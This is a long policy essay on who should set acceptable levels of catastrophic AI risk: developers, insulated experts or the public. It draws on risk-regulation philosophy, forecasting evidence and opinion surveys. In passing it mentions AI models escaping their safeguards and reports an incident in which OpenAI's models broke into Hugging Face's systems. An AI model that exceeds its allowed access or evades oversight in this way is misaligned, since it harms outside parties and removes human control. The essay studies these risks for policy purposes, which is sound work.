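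Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that an AI model would kill everyone, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this number deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny chances of enormous losses. He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2023 was willing to accept a 2% chance that AI development leads to extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström names no limit of his own, but he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and says that developers should have to prove it is small.

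A limit on the total risk from AI can't be reused as the limit for each model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk below 2%, each release would have to stay below about 0.06%. Several companies that each allow themselves a small risk could together exceed a limit that all of them accept.

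Häggström's conclusion depends heavily on his own estimate of the risk, which many experts would reject, but his argument about consent depends on it less. He expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing goes wrong, and he thinks companies need some form of collective consent before doing this to people.

### The developers' defence

A developer could reply that stopping would put rivals who care less about safety ahead. It could add that AI will benefit people everywhere, and that while the companies wait, people will die of diseases AI might have helped to cure. It could also argue that governments know what the companies are doing and have chosen to allow it, and that nobody held a worldwide vote on electricity, cars or vaccines, which most people are glad to have.

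The point about rivals is the strongest. If a careful company lowers the total risk by staying in the race, stopping would make the public less safe. But the industry's history suggests that companies reason this way too easily. By Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but each added a developer that could go ahead alone. In the earlier example, going from one developer to four raises the chance of a wrong release from 20% to 59%.

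A company that keeps developing AI only because its rivals would should welcome a rule that stops all of them. Altman and Amodei seem to accept this, since Rai reports that in September 2026 both called for slower development. Until such a rule exists, a company may have a good reason to keep going, but that gives it no more right than anyone else to decide how strict the rule should be.

About 60 million people die each year. If an AI system would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths, as many as the expected deaths from a 0.75% chance of killing everyone alive. Even then, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the system would prevent only 1% of deaths, a reduction of more than 0.0075 points would be enough. This rough estimate ignores future generations, as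 well as Aaronson's hope that AI will protect people from other catastrophes. The real disagreement is over how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It might reduce it a lot if companies spent the year improving their safeguards, or not at all if less careful rivals spent it catching up.

Legal permission carries some weight in a democracy, because legislators could forbid a risky release if they wanted to. But as the previous section showed, the law in both Europe and the United States mostly lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company can't show that its tolerance is right by citing that law. Permission from a single country is also weak evidence that the world accepts a risk. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national laws recreates the unilateralist's curse among nations, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely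 to allow it.

Developers are right that no technology has had universal consent. Häggström agrees that giving every person a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people. The unilateralist's curse applies to vetoes too. If any one of five regulators could block a good model, and each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly doing so, the model would be blocked 67% of the time, and with eight billion vetoes it would almost certainly be blocked.

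Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. *Gain-of-Function Research* applies this view to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Driving arguably meets the condition, because drivers put each other at risk and also gain from being allowed to drive. The shared benefits of AI could help developers meet it too, but developers would have to show that the people exposed, including those who will rarely use AI, can expect to gain on balance. They would also have to show that the system for deciding which risks to take is fair, which is hard to show if the main beneficiaries set the limit.

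Häggström wants collective consent rather than individual vetoes, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In 2025, he thought neither condition was met. Such an election could give a government the authority to set a limit, but voters choose between parties, so the government could not infer from the result what probability of catastrophe voters would accept.

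## The case for deferring to expert estimates

If developers should not set the limit on AI risk for everyone, a government could give the job to specialists with no commercial stake in AI. Technocrats developed this argument in debates about toxic waste, asbestos and nuclear power.

### How the argument runs

Stephen Breyer, an American judge, made the best-known version of the case in a 1993 book, a year before he joined the Supreme Court. Zubler (1994) retells the book's examples in a review with the same title, *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. At a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million raised the number of days a year that a child could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245. The site was a swamp where no children ate the soil, and more than half of the volatile chemicals would have evaporated by 2000 anyway.

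Agencies also put very different values on a life. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion per life. Some rules did more harm than good. Regulations on sewage disposal would save one life every five years but encourage incineration, which would cause two extra cancer deaths a year.

Breyer described a vicious circle in which the public overestimates a danger and Congress responds with a strict law. The science is too uncertain to show that the resulting rules are right, so they look arbitrary. The public then trusts regulators less, and Congress comes under pressure to be stricter still.

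To break the circle, Breyer wanted a small central group of civil servants with experience in several agencies. The group would work at a distance from everyday politics, comparing hazards across the government and moving resources from small ones to large ones. Senator Joe Biden called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" at his confirmation hearings. Breyer had already answered this charge in the book, arguing that Congress and the public can oversee one group with published criteria more easily than a mass of separate decisions.

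The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found further support for Breyer in research on how people think about risk. His paper *The Laws of Fear* (2001) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of health risks with that of its experts. The public's top five included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, polluted waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high concern. The experts rated indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as high risks, but the public put both at the bottom of its list. The agency noted that its spending seemed to follow the public's priorities.

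In *Dealing with Risk*, the policy scholar Howard Margolis explains such gaps by arguing that experts usually weigh an activity's benefits against its dangers, while laypeople often notice only one side. In an example that Sunstein retells, parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was very small. The asbestos remained as dangerous as before, but the parents turned against its removal once the work closed schools for weeks and they could see the drawbacks.

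Sunstein developed the argument in *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005). Discover's *The Sunstein Also Rises* quotes *Risk and Reason* as saying that "when ordinary people disagree with experts, it is often because ordinary people are confused." *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a critical review of *Laws of Fear*, summarises the book's proposal as giving authority to politically insulated experts who use cost-benefit analysis.

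The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts estimate risks more accurately than the public does.
2. Money and attention are limited, so spending them on the wrong hazards costs lives.
3. An insulated agency can compare hazards consistently, while elected politicians tend to follow public alarm.
4. Therefore, an insulated agency should set the government's priorities, using expert estimates.

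Sunstein takes a technocratic position, but he doesn't want experts to overrule the public on everything or set the risk tolerance as they see fit. In *Misfearing* (2006), he writes that democracies respond to people's values but not to their errors. He had already accepted in 2001 that a government may reasonably do more about dangers that are hard to avoid, involve special suffering or mainly threaten children. He also warned that regulators who rely on statistics alone will lose the public confidence they need.

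### What wrong priorities cost

Suppose an agency has $200 million a year and must spend all of it on one of two hazards (all the numbers are invented):

| | Waste sites (feared) | Radon in homes (neglected) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year if the agency does nothing | 10 | 2,000 |
| Lives saved a year by spending $200 million | 8 | 400 |
| Cost per life saved | $25 million | $500,000 |

The agency saves 400 people a year if it follows its experts, but only 8 if it defers to the public's fears.

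The experts would have to be wrong by a factor of 50 about the relative benefits before cleaning up the waste sites became the better choice. Moderate public dread of toxic waste wouldn't change the result either. If the public regards a death from toxic waste as five times as bad as a death from radon, cleaning up the waste sites counts as saving 40 lives, compared with 400 for radon. Breyer's real figures are even further apart. The waste rule cost $4.2 billion per life saved. At the cabin rule's cost per life, that money would save 42,000 people, if that many were dying in cabin fires.

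A weakness of the example is that it assumes the agency can move the money. Companies bear much of the cost of regulation, so if the government drops an expensive waste rule, they keep the savings, and nobody has to spend them on radon. Sunstein says a more sensible allocation could save tens of thousands of lives, tens of billions of dollars, or both, but it would save the lives only if someone redirected the resources.

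Politicians may also refuse to create the agency. *Reforming Risk Regulation* (2016) concludes that most reform proposals conflict strongly with democratic responsiveness, the principle elected officials care about most when designing programmes. The only plausible way it identifies to make policy more coherent is to give agencies more resources, and so more control over the public agenda.

For AI, the argument could support either more or less regulation of catastrophic risk. If catastrophe is extremely unlikely, it resembles the waste sites, and the government should worry more about fraud or faulty medical software. If the experts who estimate its probability at several per cent are right, it is more like radon and calls for more regulation.

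### What the argument needs

The technocratic argument works only under four conditions. The experts must know more than the public about the hazard in question. They must broadly agree, or the agency will have to choose which of them to follow. They must be disinterested, since a stake in the outcome can bias an estimate. Their estimates must also be separable from their values. Otherwise the agency adopts the experts' values along with their estimates, even though nobody chose the experts for their values.

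AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk, and many of those who know the most work for developers. But even experts who agreed and had no stake in AI might know too little, or might be unable to keep their values out of their estimates.

### Whether experts know enough about AI catastrophe

Aviation experts can check their forecasts. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and investigators study the serious accidents. Suppose one engineer thinks a part will fail once in a million flights, and another thinks once in ten million. Over 30 million flights, the first expects about 30 failures and the second about 3. They will soon know who was right, and the one who was wrong can correct her methods.

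Researchers who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no such record to learn from. Suppose one of them puts the chance at 10% a year and another at 0.1% (also invented), and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that happening is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, under the first estimate and 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%, under the second. Someone who began by thinking both researchers equally likely to be right should now favour the second by about 74% to 26%, which is too little to settle a hundredfold disagreement.

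Without data on how often something happens, experts may be no better than anyone else at judging its probability. A hostile review of Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* draws this conclusion from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They found that experts without such data made the same errors as laypeople, even if they had doctorates in statistics and had been warned about those errors. The reviewer adds that risk analyses are typically wrong by a factor of 10,000 to a million. The review gives no source for this figure, but even a hundredfold error could reverse the choice between waste sites and radon.

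A 2022 forecasting tournament provides more direct evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate track records, answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The outcomes of 38 are now known. Experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

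This supports the first premise more clearly than the older research on risk perception, in which reviewers found little sign that experts were more accurate. But individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, so a regulator who defers to experts should consult many of them.

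Both groups underestimated AI progress, but knowing the field helped the experts come closer. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

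The forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including human extinction, so a regulator can't use their record so far to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

Some parts of the problem are easier to test than others. For a model to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, it would have to try to get around its safeguards, succeed, and then do enormous damage. Researchers can measure how often models try and how often the safeguards hold, and incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face give them real cases to study. They can't test the final step, the damage itself. A regulator therefore has good reason to defer to experts on the steps researchers can test, but much less reason to defer to an overall figure such as 3%.

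### Whether estimates can be separated from values

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

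Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and set a limit on the role of values. As Cairns explains in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, but may not treat them as evidence. Because an error would be disastrous, a tester could reasonably insist on more tests before calling an AI model safe, but her employer's need for revenue would not justify calling it safe.

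A little algebra shows how much the demand for evidence can matter. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of calling a dangerous model safe, and F the cost of calling a safe model dangerous. Calling the model safe has the lower expected cost if p × M is less than (1 − p) × F, which means that

p < F / (F + M)

Suppose two testers agree that a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous. One thinks missing a danger is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so she sets her limit at 10% and reports that the model is safe. The other thinks it is 99 times as bad, so he sets his limit at 1% and reports that the model is dangerous. A regulator who saw only the reports would think the testers disagreed about the evidence.

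Real claims about AI safety often have this form. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading AI research conference, distinguishes the descriptive claim that a model got a certain score on a test from the normative claim that it is "safe enough". One of its examples is a developer's statement that a model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure. According to the proposal, developers describe their methods for such evaluations vaguely and use only internal testers, so outsiders can't tell what "low" means.

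The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. In the example, both testers would report 4%, and the regulator would compare that figure with the risk tolerance. This is a good answer to the problem of the two testers, and any regulator who separates estimates from tolerances relies on it.

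But someone still has to produce the 4%. Rudner anticipated this reply, pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability has already decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Experts can partly meet this objection by giving a range, but choices about scope are harder to avoid. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of catastrophe must decide how many deaths make an event a catastrophe, how far ahead to look and whether to include deliberate misuse. She also needs a baseline, because much of the danger may exist anyway if a rival is about to release a similar model. From the same evidence, she might report a 0.2% chance of extinction within five years or a 6% chance of a disaster that kills a million people within thirty (invented figures). Both answers could be honest, but a developer would prefer to publish the first.

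Experts must also choose a model of how the harm could happen. The Notre Dame reviewer points out that most hazardous materials go untested, so analysts calculate the probability of harm from mathematical models, with no frequency data to check them against. An analyst choosing between a cautious model and a less cautious one is deciding which kind of error to risk. The reviewer considers cost-benefit analysis necessary but rejects Sunstein's view of it as purely factual "sound science".

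A regulator can reduce the influence of these choices by asking every expert the same precisely worded question and requesting results from several models. If the estimated risk is below the tolerance in every model, the choice of model makes no difference, but if it is below in only some, someone has to decide how cautious to be.

### Which choices need democratic control

Scientists make so many value judgments that consulting the public about each one would leave them little time for research. Cairns proposes that only some of these judgments need direct democratic control, and uses the 2009 swine flu outbreak to show which ones.

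In 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". It dropped that phrase in May 2009, while a new flu virus was spreading, and in June it declared a pandemic, which signalled governments to activate their emergency plans. The virus turned out to be mild. The WHO's director-general had the authority to declare a pandemic and took advice from a 15-person emergency committee that deliberated in private. The Council of Europe later criticised the WHO for removing the requirement of severity.

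Cairns separates the question of whether the evidence about the virus justified a strong response, which is a matter of inductive risk, from the question of what the word "pandemic" should mean. The second question involves what Cairns calls "ontic risk", the danger of defining a category in a way that has bad consequences. A broad definition of a pandemic leads to overreaction, and a narrow one to slow responses.

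Courts already treat these judgments differently. Legislators define slander, and a jury decides whether the evidence against a particular defendant is strong enough. The jury should ignore public opinion about the case, but its verdict is still under democratic control because the jury must apply the legislators' definition. A jury that rewrote the definition to convict someone would be abusing its power, and Cairns thinks the WHO did something similar.

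Under this arrangement, a democratic body would decide what counts as an AI catastrophe, over what period and against what baseline, and experts would judge the evidence about each AI model. Experts could no longer reach a reassuringly low estimate by counting only extinction within five years. The organisation applying the definition could not change it when it became inconvenient, as developers can now do with their own frameworks.

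The comparison with courts supports more democratic control than Cairns asks for. The law sets the standard of proof that juries apply. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal trials because convicting an innocent person is widely thought to be worse than acquitting a guilty one. The two testers in the example similarly disagreed over whether missing a danger is 9 or 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They can't determine the right ratio from technical knowledge of AI, so elected representatives should set that standard as well.

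## The case for counting public values about dread, control and consent

Sunstein accepts that a government may reasonably do more about dangers that are hard to avoid. If so, someone has to decide which features of a risk deserve extra weight. The rating studies suggest candidates, since people dread harms they see as catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and unfairly distributed. But a survey can only show that people care about these features. Each feature would need its own moral argument to justify a stricter limit.

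In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defends much of the public's side. The book begins with American protests against dangerous sites. Residents in New Jersey took officials hostage after being shut out of a decision on a hazardous waste facility, and townspeople in Illinois dug trenches across the access roads to a landfill. Industry blamed ignorance and paranoia. Activists compared the sites to the Vietnam War, which the government had also imposed on people without their free, informed consent. Shrader-Frechette thinks the truth lies between these two views. She agrees that many people know little science, but denies that this is the only reason they resist risks that others impose on them.

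Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and the statistical expectation of harm. A regulator who defines risk as expected harm has left out consent and fairness before the analysis starts.

### Catastrophe and irreversible loss

Suppose one AI model gives bad medical advice that kills 80 people a year, and another has a one in 100 million chance each year of killing all eight billion people (the numbers are invented). Both cause 80 expected deaths a year. But after a year the deaths from bad advice would show up in hospital records, and the regulator could withdraw that model. The second model would almost certainly have killed nobody, so it would stay on the market. Over ten years, the first model would kill 80 people, and the second would cause about 800 expected deaths.

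A good reason to limit irreversible harm more strictly is that nobody can learn from the mistake and correct it. A catastrophe can also do damage that a count of immediate deaths leaves out. A disaster that killed a tenth of the population might destroy the hospitals, food supplies and governments that the survivors needed, and extinction would prevent all future generations.

A technocrat can reply that a careful analyst would include these losses in the estimate, and that giving catastrophes extra weight would then count them twice. Dying in a large accident is no worse for the victim than dying in a small one. Suppose a regulator can prevent either one accident that would kill 1,000 people or many small ones that would kill 2,000 in total. Under a rule that triples the weight of deaths in large accidents, the regulator would save the 1,000, and the other 2,000 could fairly object that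 their lives counted for less.

This reply defeats the argument for giving a harm extra weight because of its size alone, but a regulator still needs to account for irreversibility. Permanent loss of human control over AI is the clearest case, even if nobody died at first, because people could not reverse it the way a government can recall a faulty car or repeal a bad law. If a model helped criminals defraud a million people, by contrast, courts and banks could repair at least some of the damage.

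### Lack of control

Shrader-Frechette leaves personally chosen risks, such as diet drinks, out of her argument because people can avoid them. A driver who feels unsafe can slow down, but someone who lives next to a chemical plant has to rely on its owner and the regulator. The resident's lack of control is a reason for a stricter limit because the limit replaces precautions the resident would otherwise take.

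However, people often feel in control when they are not. Many feel safer driving than flying, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. If a regulator made flights more expensive to reassure people who dislike depending on a pilot, some travellers would drive instead, and more people would die. A regulator should therefore consider how much people can actually reduce a risk, and ignore how much in control they feel.

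Lack of control also can't justify unlimited spending. Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules for cars were based on spending $30,000 per life saved, while rules for the steel industry were based on $5 million. Drivers probably have more control over their safety than steelworkers do, which may justify some of the difference, but hardly a factor of 167.

People have more control over their exposure to some uses of AI than to others. A customer who distrusts an AI tax adviser can check its answers or hire an accountant. Hugging Face had no such choice when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and patients can't protect themselves from an AI attack on their hospital by refusing to use AI. A regulator could reasonably be lenient about errors in tax advice and strict about models that might escape.

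### Consent and what can replace it

Hansson defends a right against risk exposure that works much like the right against assault, which a surgeon would violate by cutting a patient without consent. In his view, averaging outcomes by their probability can't settle which risks people may impose, because rights, consent, fairness and intentions matter too.

Consent also lets people apply their own risk tolerance. The parent of a sick child might accept a one in 1,000 chance of disaster in exchange for a model that could find a cure, while her neighbour might refuse. If each could decide separately, both could have what they wanted.

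People can't decide separately whether to accept the risk of a global catastrophe from AI, because the same AI model endangers them all. Giving everyone a veto would block almost any technology, so a regulator needs a substitute for individual consent.

Hypothetical consent means that people would agree if they understood the facts and someone asked them. It works when the person can't answer and her interests are clear, as when doctors operate on an unconscious patient. A developer who says that any reasonable person would accept its model is in a weaker position, because most of those people could be asked. Even if the developer guessed their answer correctly, it would not have their permission, just as a homeowner has not sold her house merely because she would have accepted a fair price.

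Under representative consent, people elect a government, and the government decides for them. This can replace millions of separate agreements, and people who lose one election have a chance to win the next. Irreversible decisions, such as one that leads to human extinction, remove that chance. Elections also leave out people in other countries. Americans are only about 4% of the world's population, so Congress would represent few of the people exposed to a global catastrophe.

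Compensated consent means accepting a risk in return for something, as workers do when they take dangerous jobs for higher pay. Shrader-Frechette cites a poll in which only 10 to 12% of Americans would voluntarily live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste facility. Some of the others might agree if paid enough, and the amount they required would show how much the risk bothered them.

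A payment is evidence of consent only if people were free to refuse it. A company that pays people afterwards, without having asked for their consent, is paying damages. People with few alternatives may also accept bad terms, and no one could be compensated after human extinction.

Foreigners can at least answer for themselves through their governments, which could negotiate a treaty, demand contributions to a disaster fund, or refuse consent. Without such talks, a developer's home government can only guess how much risk foreigners would accept, and it benefits from guessing high.

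Future people can't answer, vote or accept money, so their consent can only be hypothetical. A government could act as their trustee and ask what limit they would want. They would probably accept some risk for technology that made them healthier and richer, but would have little reason to accept more risk so that people living today could have it five years sooner. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's existence wrongs that person. That disagreement doesn't affect the trustee's argument when the danger is a permanent loss of control, because people would still be born and have to live in that world.

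### Unfair distribution

A total may not show who gains and who loses. In another invented example, a model would save 100 lives a year in countries with good hospitals, but criminals would use it to attack clinics with weak computer security in poorer countries, killing 60 people a year. The model would save 40 lives a year overall, but the benefit would go to people other than those put at risk.

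Shrader-Frechette objects to judging hazards by the probability of death alone and wants regulators to consider how fairly the risk is distributed. Hansson requires that a system of risk-taking work to the advantage of each person exposed, which would also rule out this release unless people in the poorer countries got enough in return.

The obvious objection is that blocking the model would save 60 lives but lose 100. Equalizing the risk isn't always an improvement either, since a developer could do that by exposing the rich countries to the danger too. It would be better to release the model and use some of the gains to protect the clinics.

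Fairness therefore often supports a condition on release more strongly than a ban. A regulator could require the developer to give the clinics a defensive version of the model, and help them use it, months before anyone else gets access. If the developer can't protect the clinics, the case for a stricter limit is much stronger. Fairness is less relevant to extinction, which would kill both rich and poor.

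### Whether a democracy must respect beliefs as well as values

These arguments give the public a role in setting the risk tolerance. Shrader-Frechette goes further in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* (1995). She considers it unwise to rigidly separate assessing risks from managing them, and argues that, as a matter of procedural fairness, the public should have a voice in both.

Consulting the public makes sense at the start of an assessment, when analysts list the hazards they will study. A nurse may know of a way for an AI system to harm patients that no AI researcher has thought of. But a public vote can't change how likely a model is to escape its safeguards.

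Shrader-Frechette criticises engineers such as Starr for underestimating the role of ethics in judgments of risk. But she also says that risk has a scientific side, and she criticises the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky for reducing it to a social construct. Their ideas later influenced the law professor Dan Kahan, who in 2005 began a dispute with Sunstein over how much a democracy should respect public beliefs about risk.

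In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein explained public fear mainly by mental shortcuts. For example, people think a danger is likely if they can easily remember a case of it. Kahan, in his 2005 Balkinization blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, calls this the "irrational weigher model", in which people try to weigh costs against benefits but do it badly.

Kahan and colleagues proposed a "cultural evaluator" model instead, in which people judge an activity by how well it fits their idea of a good society and form factual beliefs to match. Someone who admires free enterprise tends to see industry as safe, while someone who blames industry for inequality tends to see it as dangerous. This would explain why opinions on unrelated risks, such as guns and climate change, divide along the same political lines. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative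 Republicans thought human activity was warming the planet. Mental shortcuts that everyone uses can't easily explain such a gap.

According to Kahan and colleagues, if fears express values, then cost-benefit analysis by experts removes factual mistakes from the law but also detaches it from people's ideas of how society should be. They added that this detachment might be the best defence of Sunstein's proposal, because a dry calculation can spare a divided country a fight over whose way of life the law endorses.

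Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of "bounded rationality", meaning that people with limited time, knowledge and attention rely on shortcuts, such as taking their beliefs from others. He holds that democracies should respond to people's values but not to their errors. On that principle, a false belief should carry no more weight in law because a whole community shares it.

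Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions as products of bounded rationality. They denied that bounded rationality explains cultural cognition. Whether the law should be guided by beliefs that people form through cultural cognition was a separate question, and their answer was "sometimes". They conceded that they had overstated their case if they seemed to want democracies to respect every such belief, however wrong.

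Nobody had yet tested the psychological claim. Kahan's group spent the next decade testing it, as he describes in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). If shortcuts caused these conflicts, people who reasoned more carefully should have agreed more with the experts and with each other. Instead, the group found that the most reflective people were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

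In the group's experiment *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, participants had to interpret a table of results. People who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, this skill helped mainly if the right answer suited their politics. On topics without a political divide, such as food colourings, people with more scientific knowledge agreed more with experts, as Sunstein would expect.

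Kahan's group therefore seems to have the better explanation of politically divisive risks. A belief can still be false when someone defends it skillfully, and Sunstein is right that officials need not act on false beliefs. But the research shows that regulators can't assume that people who disagree with experts have failed to think, or that people who accepted the experts' facts would also accept their policy.

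Sunstein's principle also gives little guidance when the facts are unsettled. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% agrees with some experts and disagrees with others, so a regulator can't dismiss that figure as an error or claim that a different one is more scientific.

### A test for separating values from errors

Both sides could accept that a judgment about risk expresses a value if the person would keep it after accepting the correct facts. Such a judgment should count towards the risk tolerance, whereas one she would drop depended on a mistake.

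A hospital manager might object when developers test hacking agents that could escape and attack her network, believing that escaped agents have already killed patients. If investigators convinced her that the agents had killed nobody, and that the chance of a serious attack on her hospital was one in 10,000 a year (an invented figure), she would be relieved. But she would still object, because the developer gains from the test and never asked the hospital. That objection doesn't depend on her factual mistake, so it should count. A regulator could respond by setting a stricter limit for tests that endanger outsiders, or by requiring the developer to get those outsiders' agreement.

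Her neighbour wants the government to ban an AI model that forecasts the weather, because he has read that it can shut down the power grid. Engineers show him that it only produces forecasts and has no connection to the grid, and he drops his demand. Because his demand depended on a false belief, the regulator should not restrict the model on his account, however frightened he was.

When experts disagree about how large a risk is, the regulator can ask members of the public whether they would accept it at both the lowest and the highest estimate. If someone would reject a model whether its chance of causing a catastrophe was 0.1% or 5%, the regulator can use that answer before the experts agree.

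A judgment that people keep after learning the facts isn't always a good reason for a limit. Someone who dislikes a company's owner might still want its model banned after learning that it was perfectly safe, but that view has nothing to do with risk. The regulator also has to ask why people hold their views, and give weight to reasons such as irreversible loss, lack of control, lack of consent or unfairness.

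The test applies to calm as well as to fear. Sunstein's "misfearing" covers both people who fear safe things and people who neglect serious risks. Someone may be happy to let developers decide because he thinks a government agency must approve each new model, as it does with medicines. Neither European nor American rules require this. If he would want a stricter limit once he knew that, his calm is no better a guide to his values than the neighbour's fear of the weather model.

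## How to measure what the public will tolerate

Pollsters can ask people how worried they are about AI, which policies they support, or how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for some benefit. A regulator needs answers to the last question to set a limit, but pollsters seldom ask it.

### Worry, policy support and tolerance

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some may have had a one in five chance in mind, and others one in a million. Worry also isn't a reliable sign that people want something done. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters run from 29 May to 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but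 only 6% named it as one of their top two issues.

Questions about policy come closer to what a regulator needs, and some include a tradeoff. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, cites a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But a person's support for a policy still depends on both her estimate of the risk and her tolerance for it.

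Someone whose only concern is catastrophe will want to pause AI development if she thinks the risk of continuing is higher than the highest risk she would tolerate. Her support for a pause therefore shows only that her tolerance is below her estimate of the risk. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) mentions an earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%. If someone with that estimate wants a pause, her tolerance could be 14% or one in a billion. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model with a 1% risk could not tell from her answer whether she would accept that risk.

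A tolerance question replaces r with a number the pollster chooses. The pollster might ask a respondent whether she would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in return for cures for several major diseases. For that benefit, t is below 1% if she refuses and at least 1% if she agrees. The pollster can narrow the range by repeating the question with other probabilities.

### The Queensland survey

In 2025, University of Queensland researchers surveyed 933 Australians about the AI risks they would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate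 change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

Noetel doesn't reproduce the questions or explain how the researchers recruited the 933 people, who may have been unusually interested in AI. UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) names the technical report behind the article as the *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the team compiled in November 2025. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the "half" who refused could be a narrow majority or a narrow minority of the country.

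The question about a 1% risk comes closest to measuring tolerance. The answers suggest that the typical respondent's limit is near 1% when the benefits are enormous. Since tolerance rises with expected benefit, the limit for a model that only made office work easier should be much lower, but the answers don't show by how much.

The question about delay measures how long people would wait for a safer technology. Backing the ten-year delay does not mean accepting the remaining 0.5% risk, because someone who never wanted advanced AI at all would also have chosen to wait.

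Whether the delay is sensible depends on what "catastrophic" means. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would prevent 36 million expected deaths for each year of delay, so waiting would save lives unless AI could prevent more than half of all deaths. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, gives more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. For a disaster that killed one million, the same cut would prevent only 4,500 expected deaths per year of delay, and a modest medical advance could save more lives than that.

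### The comparison with flying

Noetel says that expert assessments imply AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so that would mean at least 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI. He also compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which gives about the same total if each plane carries about 330 people.

For the probability, he cites forecasters with proven track records, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. He doesn't say which figure he used or how many deaths he assumed, but the arithmetic narrows the possibilities. Over the roughly 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year come to 45 million. If the probability is 2%, the average catastrophe must kill 2.25 billion people:

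0.02 × 2.25 billion ÷ 75 = 600,000 expected deaths a year

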